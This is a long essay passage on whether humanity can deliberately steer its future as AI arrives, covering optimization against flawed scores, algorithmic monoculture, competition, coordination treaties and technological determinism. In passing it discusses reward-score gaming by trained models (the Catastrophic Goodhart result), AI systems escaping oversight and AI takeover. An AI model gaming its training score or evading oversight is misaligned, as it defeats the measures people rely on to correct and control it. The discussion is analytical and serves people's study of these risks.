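If the errors are normally distributed, a wider search keeps finding better timetables, but if they are heavy-tailed, it finds better ones at first and then worse ones. Among a million candidates, some timetable has an error so large that it wins, even though it is hardly better than one chosen at random. A town that tested the system on ten timetables would not notice the problem, because both kinds of error give almost identical results with so few candidates.

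*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result about training AI models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim for it. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, hoping to protect it from flaws in the score it is trained to maximize. If the errors in that score are heavy-tailed, the model can still earn an arbitrarily high score while doing no more good than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, more optimization can increase the true value without limit.

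So the danger depends on the distributions of both the errors and the true values. If a few timetables were enormously better than the rest, the true values could have tails as heavy as those of the errors. When the two distributions are identical, half of the gain is real again, and a wide search is worthwhile. A town could also rescore the leading timetables with a second, independent method, which would catch many of the flukes. But in practice, errors may not be independent of value. A system that scores timetables only by speed may find the fastest one by cutting stops that frail passengers need.

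### How hard markets and natural selection search

The skeptic can point out that older processes also optimize flawed measures, sometimes intensely. Farming spread even though many early farmers had poorer health, and Farrell and colleagues note that market prices may leave out harms such as carbon emissions.

| Process | What determines the winner | How the search proceeds | How people can catch a harmful winner |
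|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection and competition between societies | Survival and growth in numbers | Many groups at once, over generations | Often they can't, because the change is too slow to notice |
| Markets | Profit | Many firms at once, over months or years | They see the harm at some firms and stop buying or change the law |
| Capable AI | A score that developers or users choose | Possibly millions of options before anyone tries one | They check the winner before using it, or discover the harm afterward |

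An AI system that scored 1,000 timetables a second would get through a million in under 17 minutes. Twenty bus companies that each tried one new timetable a year would need 50,000 years to try as many. But a million small businesses could try a million ideas in a year, so markets can also search widely, as can natural selection given enough time.

AI differs more clearly from a market in that it can choose an option before anyone has tried it. In a market, people have to live with each trial, so they have a chance to notice a bad idea at one firm before it spreads to the rest. An AI system can reject 999,999 bus timetables without any passenger having to use them, which is a real benefit. But the timetable it selects is also untested, and its score is only a prediction of how well it will work.

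Concentration makes this problem worse. If a hundred towns use the same scoring program, they may all adopt timetables with the same flaw, and then no town will have better results that could help the others identify it.

### Whether rivals and users can correct it

Even complete monoculture may do less harm than its critics expect. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer the fear that one hiring algorithm would lock some people out of every job by pointing out that the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether the firms share an algorithm (2 of 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of 36 possible pairs of rankings). A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and fix, because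 hiring outcomes depend directly on one ranking.

Raghavan, whose earlier work with Kleinberg helped start the debate, accepts part of the criticism. He and Hedden agree that a single algorithm loses information that several different ones of similar quality would supply, and that it tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates over promising unknowns. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as using them separately, but they doubt whether this is practical. The Colombian results give some reason for that doubt, since a simple vote among the models did worse than the best single model.

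Users can also ask for something different. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways across twelve topics, for example by telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they didn't test whether the answers were any good. A company could make such changes for all users, which would add variety, but the company would still be choosing the default.

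Farrell and colleagues argue that people brought earlier information technologies under some control by creating institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, and that this took concerted, sustained effort. The same may be possible for AI, but it would take deliberate collective action, which the skeptic says has never set humanity's course.

On the whole, the concentration of choice under AI looks different only in degree from what came before. States have long set one rule for millions of people, and Runciman notes that the Catholic Church has kept extraordinary reach for two thousand years. AI models can affect a wider range of small decisions, from a town's buses to a wedding toast, but people also share many ideas without AI.

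Stronger optimization is also a difference of degree, but a large enough one could have consequences that are hard to predict from earlier experience. In the heavy-tailed example, comparing a hundred timetables helps the town, but comparing a million by the same procedure gives it almost nothing. Nobody has shown that the scores people would use for large social choices have heavy-tailed errors, so the claim that AI choice differs in kind remains unproven. Still, the skeptic can't dismiss the danger on the grounds that markets and states have always used bad measures, because most of them never searched so many options before anyone had to live with the result.

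## The case that AI offers the first real chance to choose

If the arguments about participation and search are right, AI would take away something people already have. But one can answer the skeptic without that claim. One can accept that nobody chose farming, states or industry, and that no generation has yet controlled humanity's future, and still argue that AI might remove some of the obstacles that made control impossible. If so, people might soon get their first chance to choose humanity's direction, and they could lose it.

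### A first and last opportunity

One commenter on Garfinkel's note grants that humanity has had no meaningful control over its future and predicts that AI will now take control one way or the other. The commenter concludes that shaping that transition is "our first and last opportunity to take control".

The commenter admits that this is less likely to be true than the weaker claim that AI is one opportunity among several. But a last chance matters more than one of many, so it might still make sense to base most work on AI risk on the stronger claim. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that AI is the last opportunity and a 70% chance that another will follow, which people would have an 80% chance of using successfully. Missing the present opportunity loses 100 points if it is the last one and an average of 20 if it isn't. The expected loss is then 30 points from the first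 case and 14 from the second, so about two-thirds of it comes from the less likely case. If the chance that AI is the last opportunity were only 5%, the figures would be 5 and 19, and the argument for relying on the stronger claim would be much weaker.

The prediction that AI will take control one way or the other is doubtful. Companies and governments could all keep their AI systems obedient while competition pushed the world in a direction that neither people nor machines had chosen. The chance to choose might then remain for a long time, or never come.

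Assadi argues that for most of the past ten thousand years, nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems. The failure to choose in the past therefore gives skeptics limited evidence about what people can do once they have better tools.

### The Choice Transition

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas place this possibility in a much longer history by asking which forces matter most in explaining events at a given time. Ten billion years ago the answer was physics, ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it might have been culture. The older forces continued to operate, so dinosaurs obeyed the laws of physics even though physics alone explains them poorly.

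Each force gave rise to the next without anyone planning it. Early humans could think ahead about a hunt, but they didn't know how large the world was, let alone how their customs would change it. People made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, and followed taboos without knowing what the taboos protected them from.

Deliberate steering would break this pattern, because the people doing it could foresee new forces and shape them while they were still weak. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "Choice Transition" for the shift that makes such steering the main influence on the future. They expect it to be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, and think it may or may not have already begun. Humanity can carry out some grand projects, such as eradicating smallpox, but a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped for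 their great-great-grandchildren.

Suppose that companies run entirely by AI are about to become common. Before a Choice Transition, they spread because they are profitable, and governments react after wages have fallen. After one, people work out the likely effects in advance and then ban, tax or welcome the companies. If people welcome them, the companies might become just as powerful, but people would have accepted them knowingly. This foresight is also why steering might last once it became strong enough, since a successful steering force would have prepared for rivals that could topple an ordinary government by surprise.

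People with conflicting aims could steer humanity together, without a world ruler, if they foresaw harmful social changes and agreed to avoid them. They could still make most decisions separately. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate could qualify. Their idea therefore differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. A world with many authorities might steer well, whereas a singleton might have no long-term aims and gradually lose control. Even a Hayekian could accept a Choice Transition in which people agreed only on general rules.

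### How AI could help or hinder steering

AI could supply some of the foresight and coordination that people now lack, by predicting the effects of a policy or helping negotiators find a deal. AI systems could also choose humanity's direction themselves, alone or as part of a company or government that mixes human and machine judgment. If AI concentrated power, fewer parties would have to agree on a direction, though everyone else would lose their say.

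AI could also make competition so intense that nobody can choose a direction. Companies today can act on their owners' values partly because their rivals can't expand quickly and the rivals' staff have consciences. AI-run businesses might not have those limits. If two companies start at equal size, and one grows 5% a year while the other grows 3% because it spends some of its profits on things its owners care about, the first will be about 1.5 times as large after 20 years. If AI lets both grow ten times as fast, at 50% and 30%, the first will be more than 17 times as large. The second company gives up the same proportion of its growth in both cases, but with AI it loses nearly all its influence by doing so.

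Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that such pressure would prevent a Choice Transition forever. The competing systems would presumably still work for people, who could eventually see where competition was leading and agree to restrain it. This would not work if too many of the systems escaped oversight. Speed could also be a problem, because if AI automates research, people may have to decide who should steer, and toward what, while the world is changing quickly.

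Their best guess is that some agent or coalition will very likely steer the future at some point. This could be wrong, because the world could keep growing more complex faster than anyone's foresight improves. It also leaves open whether humanity as a whole, a few people, or non-humans would do the steering.

### Three ways to hold back competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

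A world government could ban practices that bring wealth or military power but lead to a future hardly anyone wants. It would need a monopoly on legitimate force, which no international body has. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refuse to help a country with civilian nuclear power if it believes the country is building weapons, but it can't force the country to stop. Political units have grown over the millennia from small bands to superpowers, so a world government might look like the next step, though no state has ever ruled the world.

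Faster growth might let one country conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15% to 95%. But relative to the rest of the world, Britain's economy grew about 17-fold, from 1/99 to 15/85. The same rise would take a country from 15% to only about 76%, and reaching 95% would require more than a 100-fold rise. Even 95% might not be enough, because a much poorer country with nuclear weapons can still resist. However, the first country that learned to block nuclear missiles might not need to be much richer than its rivals.

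Several powers could instead restrain competition together, if they could trust one another. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make the first country stronger, and the second cannot be sure that the first won't then demand the rest.

Assadi suggests that countries could put large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke an agreement. In the arms race described earlier, a penalty that was certain had to exceed 1 point to make holding back the better choice. If inspectors caught only one cheater in four, the deposit would have to be worth more than 4 points.

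Technology might improve inspection, perhaps through cryptographic methods that let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce a deal without further orders. But each side would have to trust the shared design. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers tried to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead.

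Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems will avoid this problem by showing each other their code, as some futurists expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code no better than people understand their own brains.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because groups could ignore their competitors and still survive. Hunter-gatherers in places such as the Andaman Islands could go on foraging while farming spread across the mainland, until farmers had ships that could reach remote islands. Distance might someday protect whole civilizations in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Until then, people would have to give up some present consumption to secure a future they might never see.

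### A lower bound on the risk

If competition is sure to decide the future unless at least one of these conditions holds, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers. The figures below are purely illustrative.

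| Imagined forecaster | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about all three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Confident that AI will make coordination easy | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Doubtful about all three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The true probability could be higher, because a condition can hold without preventing competition from deciding humanity's future. A world government might leave harmful competition alone, or collapse. Assadi points out that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left before Earth can no longer support life. The figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps power long enough for competition to decide its future. If there is a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the estimate falls from 0.18 to about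 0.16.

The assumption that nothing else could hold competition back is open to doubt. None of the three conditions clearly holds today, yet many countries can still maintain uncompetitive practices such as strict limits on nuclear power, though Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. If there were a one in four chance that something else would restrain competition for good, the first forecaster's bound would fall from 0.18 to 0.135. Someone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future must therefore be very confident about at least one of the three conditions, or about some fourth safeguard, although the calculation doesn't show that such a future is likely.

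### Competitors who don't want a deal

Agreements help only when the competing parties want to stop competing. In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if AI systems did all the work and reliably did what their owners wanted. People would lose every competition for jobs, but their values might still shape the future, just as a security guard hired to protect a child serves the parent's love without the parent doing any of the guarding. But good values might not survive if other agents had equally capable AI systems working for different values.

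In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to coordinate. Carlsmith contrasts this with "locust-like" agents, who want only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted the galaxy for any other purpose, even making paperclips, would not burn it, and so might arrive at the next one too late. Two paperclip makers could agree to slow down, but locusts would refuse because they like burning galaxies, which in Assadi's terms means there would be no bargaining range.

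Carlsmith also suggests that an agent may lose to a less constrained rival if it refuses to lie, has to protect fragile human bodies, or stops to ask whether its plans cause suffering. These constraints seem more likely to matter than a preference for burning galaxies, since they already affect some contests between people.

The remedy would be to stop ruthless agents from arising or becoming powerful. That could require frightening control over what minds people may create, how fast groups may grow, and what weapons they may build. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control, despite the risk of tyranny or stagnation. How much they would need depends partly on whether defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that they do at perhaps 80%, and estimates that leaving such agents alone would lose about 20% of the future's value.

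Even a locust world might contain some good. Building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness may come with intelligence, though nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith still thinks unrestrained competition could turn out so badly that people shouldn't simply allow it.

### Hanson's doubts about collective choice

Robin Hanson's *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025), on his blog Overcoming Bias, opens with futurists' old dream "of humanity coming together to consciously decide its fate". In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he doubts one version of that dream, in which a single AI without internal conflicts becomes all-powerful and remakes the universe to fit its values. He links the appeal of such designs to a return to the attitudes of foragers, who made important decisions by consensus and avoided open competition. Even if he is right about the appeal, that doesn't show whether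 such a design could work.

Hanson's larger worry is what he calls cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if it isn't going too fast and the driver can see and steer well enough. Cultures likewise remain viable only if there are enough of them, badly adapted ones die out, and neither their circumstances nor their customs change too quickly. In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson contrasts the present with the world of 1700.

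| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, under one worldwide elite culture |
| What eliminates badly adapted cultures | War, famine and disease | Mostly differences in birth rates, over centuries |
| Pace of change in circumstances | The world doubled in size roughly every 1,000 years | The economy doubles in less than 20 years |
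| Attitude to customs | People tried to keep them | Activists try to change them |

If Hanson is right, stopping competition would not by itself let people choose their direction. A culture without competition may drift, and the drift may eventually destroy it. He expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and nearly halt innovation, until small, fertile and insular groups such as the Amish take over. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double every 20 years. At that rate they would reach about 410 million in 200 years and pass today's world population in about 290, but only if they kept having large families and few of them left for nearly three centuries.

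Hanson's claim that variety has collapsed depends heavily on his judgment about which differences matter. He discounts differences in food, clothing and favorite films because they hardly affect which groups grow. But a reader of Overcoming Bias argues that cable television and social media have split a shared culture into many bubbles. Both may be right, since people can disagree online about almost everything and still have similar careers and small families.

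According to another post on Overcoming Bias, most possible solutions to drift would give humanity little conscious collective control over its future. Yet Hanson thinks the most promising approach is to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering". People would have to learn to manage cultures, build more competent governments, and, hardest of all in his view, come to value adaptation more. One kind of government he has in mind is futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets predict which policies would best achieve the goals people set.

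Hanson is therefore closer to Cotton-Barratt and Douglas than his skepticism suggests. But they would let people steer toward anything they value, while he wants them to make sure that their culture survives and spreads. He argues that a group that dies out can't achieve its other goals. The objection to Hayek's account of customs applies here too, though, since a culture can survive without being good.

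*A Governance Innovation Crisis* describes a culture that uses reason to keep itself adaptive, but Hanson admits that nobody has the tools for this yet and that no form of government has proved competent enough to do it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he warns that a more competent government could make drift worse by letting a society function with less competition. In October 2026 he was still warning that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt that don't involve mass death or fragmentation.

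### A choice that could become permanent

Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi explains how AI could end this turnover. AI systems need not age. They could store a detailed record of a society's values and correct errors in it, and engineers could reset any system whose goals had drifted. If such systems made the most important decisions and enforced the law, a civilization might keep the same values indefinitely.

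AI that let one generation choose the future could also prevent every later generation from choosing differently. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a ruling few who "can cut out posterity in what shape they please". If the leading powers of 1750 had had such AI, they might have made slavery permanent. An irreversible mistake may be worse than drifting without a chosen direction, which leaves some chance of recovery.

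*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) adds that a civilization could avoid extinction and an AI takeover and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill thinks people can do something about this now. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, in the same series, argues that some actions have predictable effects on the very long run. The next essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), proposes making new global institutions explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about how to govern space.

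A treaty might, for example, lapse after 20 years unless its members renewed it. That would give later people a say, but only if the officials in power by then could not renew it on their own. Delay can fail in a similar way. If most countries wait to decide who owns what in space and one doesn't, that country may decide for everyone, so even keeping the choice open requires some coordination.

### Attempts at joint limits in 2026

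Leaders of companies and governments have recently begun to discuss joint limits on AI. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

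Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and a company could then make its systems much more capable while staying under the limit. The exchange produced no binding limit on either company. Without a measure that rivals can check, even a large deposit in escrow would do little good, because nobody could tell when a company had forfeited it.

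Britain's plans are at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Governments still have to negotiate the compact, so it does not yet bind any country.

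The United States and China have gone further in talks, though not clearly in commitments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

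These talks are some evidence of a bargaining range, since both governments say they want to avoid losing control to machines. But neither has announced inspections or a penalty for breaking its word. Human control would not end the race between them. Each government could fully control its own AI systems and still build them faster than it would like, because it expects the other to do the same.

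## Whether technology leaves room for choice

Joint limits on AI can work only if people can hold back or redirect a technology that their rivals want. Technological determinists doubt this because they think technology develops along a largely fixed path and society follows it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a very strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in persuading people that full automation is coming anyway. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This interest is a reason to check their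 evidence carefully, although a commenter on one of the replies to the essay says they held similar views well before they started the company.

The image of the stream combines what people invent, when they invent it, how they use it, and who controls it, though these may not be equally fixed. Railways, for example, spread to every industrial country, but some countries nationalized them and others left them to private companies.

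### What people invent

Inventors who have never met often come up with the same thing. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found how to make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. If either man had never worked on the telephone, the world would probably still have had it.

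AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarizes a 1922 paper in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They compiled the list from histories of science and mechanical invention, and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes two such preconditions. The necessary knowledge and tools must accumulate, and a good number of investigators must focus on the problem. Governments and companies can influence the second by choosing which research to fund. Barnett and colleagues also quote Merton as saying that multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern", but the longer passage in *Classics in Historiography of Science* makes clear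 that he offered this as a hypothesis.

A list like Ogburn and Thomas's includes only successes, so it can't show how many inventions had a single inventor, or how many possible inventions nobody made. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* deals with the first problem by starting from a general list, Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Of about 190 inventions between 1800 and 1970, Potter found more than one plausible effort for 105, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The larger figure includes cases where someone only described a workable mechanism. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built it.

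Potter's list leaves out inventions that nobody made, but a simple model gives an idea of how many there could be. Suppose that successful inventors appear independently and at random, with an average of *m* for each possible invention in a given period. The chance that nobody makes a given invention is then e^−*m*, and the chance that exactly one person does is *m*e^−*m*.

| Average number of inventors (*m*) | Nobody makes it | One person does | Two or more do | Share of actual inventions with two or more inventors |
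|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 93% |

Potter's 38% matches the second row, where people miss 41% of possible inventions. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* reports surveys of hundreds of significant technologies in which two or more teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time. If "almost all" means 93%, people miss only 2%. The model is crude, because important problems attract more inventors, and an invention that people miss in one period may appear in the next. But it shows that a list of multiple inventions can be long even when people miss many possible inventions.

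Ordinary ideas seem much less likely than famous ones to be found by someone else if their first discoverer misses them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of whole fields rather than famous cases. In one, two or more teams had worked independently on only 2.9% of protein structures. If someone abandons an idea, and the chance that anyone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. For an important idea with a 10% chance a year, that figure falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust but the branches and twigs are not.

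Societies that had no contact provide another test. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* notes that indisputable proof would require rerunning history, and that ancient continents, which developed almost separately, are one of the few substitutes. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, a hereditary nobility, the number zero and standing professional armies.

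Some of these likenesses are weaker than they look. Spain didn't invent zero, which reached Europe from India by way of the Arab world, and most Aztec soldiers were commoners called up for a campaign. The list also leaves out large differences, such as the iron tools and oceangoing ships that only the Spanish had. Better evidence comes from farming, which began independently in many places, and from writing, which, according to the magazine Asterisk, people invented independently three or four times. Together with the multiple inventions, these cases make it likely that any large, inventive population would eventually find many of the same basic technologies, though we can be less confident about the details or the order.

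### When they invent it

Barnett and colleagues also claim that technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the language model in 2022. But they count from when the last prerequisite arrived, which makes the wait look short.

Other inventions were delayed much longer. People had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, so they could presumably have made hourglasses in Roman times. Yet Asterisk reports that the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter as saying that the prerequisites for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

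Separated groups can also remain unaware of each other's discoveries for a long time. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in America could help with, then learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

People have sometimes delayed the spread of a technology on purpose. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the 1770s until 1843, but smugglers still got the designs out. A commenter on one reply to Mechanize gives the example of China, which kept countries to its west from producing silk for at least three centuries, even though they had enormous incentives to learn how.

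Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, but treat this as a minor exception. It may not be minor to the people who live through the change. Another commenter observes that a car going 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall, and that the difference matters to the passengers. keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, makes a similar point about the British Empire, which was too expensive to last. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

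### How they use it

The same invention can have very different effects in different places. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) replies to Mechanize that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Archaeologists have found small clay animals on wheels, though they may not have been toys, and most come from Mexico's Gulf coast and are older than the Aztec empire.

The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals that could pull a cart. Drago rejects this because people could have pushed carts and the Incas had llamas. The handcart is a fair point, but llamas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometers from Mexico.

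Mesoamerica's lack of carts is evidence against the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. But it is poor evidence that anyone chose to do without them, because nobody knows whether Mesoamericans considered carts and rejected them. A society may lack a technology because of geography, cost or bad luck, so history could have gone differently even if people could not have steered it.

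Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but their script has thousands of characters, and carved woodblocks were usually cheaper. In Europe, where an alphabet needs only a few dozen letters, movable type transformed society. Ilija Lichkovski uses the contrast to argue that technological history diverges. *Human agency at stake*, a reply to Lichkovski, takes the reinvention as a sign that humanity needed the technology, and adds that digital type now handles Chinese easily. Both views can be right, since the invention recurred but its effects depended on where it was used, including on the local script, which neither the Chinese nor the Europeans had chosen with printing in mind.

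Electricity is better evidence of choice. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while neighboring Germany closed its last three in 2023 after decades of public argument. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country can easily restrict a technology when something else works about as well for nearly the same price, as coal, gas and hydropower do. That explanation is reasonable, but many technologies have substitutes, so Barnett and colleagues are conceding a lot of room for choice.

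People can also create a substitute deliberately. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Suppose a new power source costs three times as much as coal power, and its cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, roughly the historical rate for solar panels. After five doublings, it costs 3 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.98 times as much as coal power. Few customers would pay the full price during those doublings, but if a government covers the difference, the new source can spread without help afterward.

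Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but in 2024 they produced about a third of the world's supply. The case is still strong, because people foresaw a large-scale problem and subsidized a particular solution. A determinist could answer that solar panels already had buyers, such as satellite builders, and would eventually have become cheap without subsidies. If so, the subsidies changed when panels became cheap and how much coal people burned in the meantime, but not the final result.

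### Weapons without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues consider a technology with no substitute the real test of whether humanity has a choice. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any conventional weapon. Several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it, and the first five countries to have them all still do.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Germany and Japan could probably build them but haven't, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. A commenter notes that the world's stockpile has shrunk since the Cold War and that countries have refrained from using what remains. Some countries may do without the weapons only because an ally's arsenal protects them. Even so, the bomb's enormous military value did not determine how many countries would own it or whether they would use it.

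Barnett and colleagues' other examples of failed control are also mixed. They say Catholic monarchies tried to limit printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Yet Protestantism never took hold in Spain or Italy. Encryption is a stronger example. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for officials, but encryption software spread over the internet anyway. A program that anyone can copy for free is much harder to restrict than a bomb that requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

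They call human cloning an apparently genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country a real advantage, and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. A commenter disagrees, because copies of the greatest scientists might be immensely valuable. The commenter adds that delaying superhuman AI by even one generation could be very useful if people learned how to develop it safely in that time.

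Lichkovski also argues that a few decisions have enormous effects. On September 26, 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine. Historians disagree about how close either incident came to starting a war. Petrov's superiors would still have had to order an attack, and the story about Arkhipov rests largely on one crew member's account.

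Still, a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 could have destroyed the societies that went on to develop the internet and AI. Anyone who thinks technology's course is fixed whatever people decide has to assume that no decision leads to such a disaster. But these cases don't show humanity choosing its direction, since Petrov, for example, was trying to work out whether an alarm was real in 1983.

### Competition over long periods

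In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they are often looking at different scales. Within one society over a few decades, people may choose among many technologies and ways of using them, but across many societies over centuries, military and economic competition favors technologies that make their users stronger. Groups that refuse these technologies tend to lose wars or markets, or else they copy their rivals. The spread of farming fits this account, as does the finding that iron and cavalry came before the growth of large states.

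How long a society can refuse a technology depends on how much it loses by refusing. Suppose two countries start with equal strength, and each can deter an attack while it is at least half as strong as the other. One refuses a technology, and the other adopts it and grows faster as a result.

| Rival's extra growth | Time until the refusing country is half as strong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | About 690 years |
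| 1% a year | About 70 years |
| 10% a year | About 7 years |

In the first case, dozens of generations can live as they like. In the last, a government may have to reverse its decision before the next election. The example assumes a hostile neighbor, so an ally, an ocean or a treaty would give the refusing country more time.

A commenter on the Mechanize essay cites Japan as a society that did fairly well in isolation for a long time after its civil wars ended, without advancing technologically. The ocean helped Japan stay isolated for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan was industrializing rapidly. Its rulers had a real choice until their rivals could reach them, and much less of one after that.

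Barnett and colleagues come close to Dafoe's position when they limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago points out that this is narrower than their opening claim about the whole course of civilization. Barnett and colleagues also treat competition as permanent, whereas Dafoe holds that people have more room to choose where competition is weaker.

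Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objects to Mechanize on these grounds. Kulveit accepts that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent, but thinks it is becoming more capable of acting on purpose, and that a civilization able to do so could decide which technologies to pursue. A comment under Kulveit's post quotes Barnett's 2023 suggestion that people might use AI to foresee a harmful transfer of power to AI systems and act against it. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than the quotation implied, and that he objects mainly to AI systems taking power by force.

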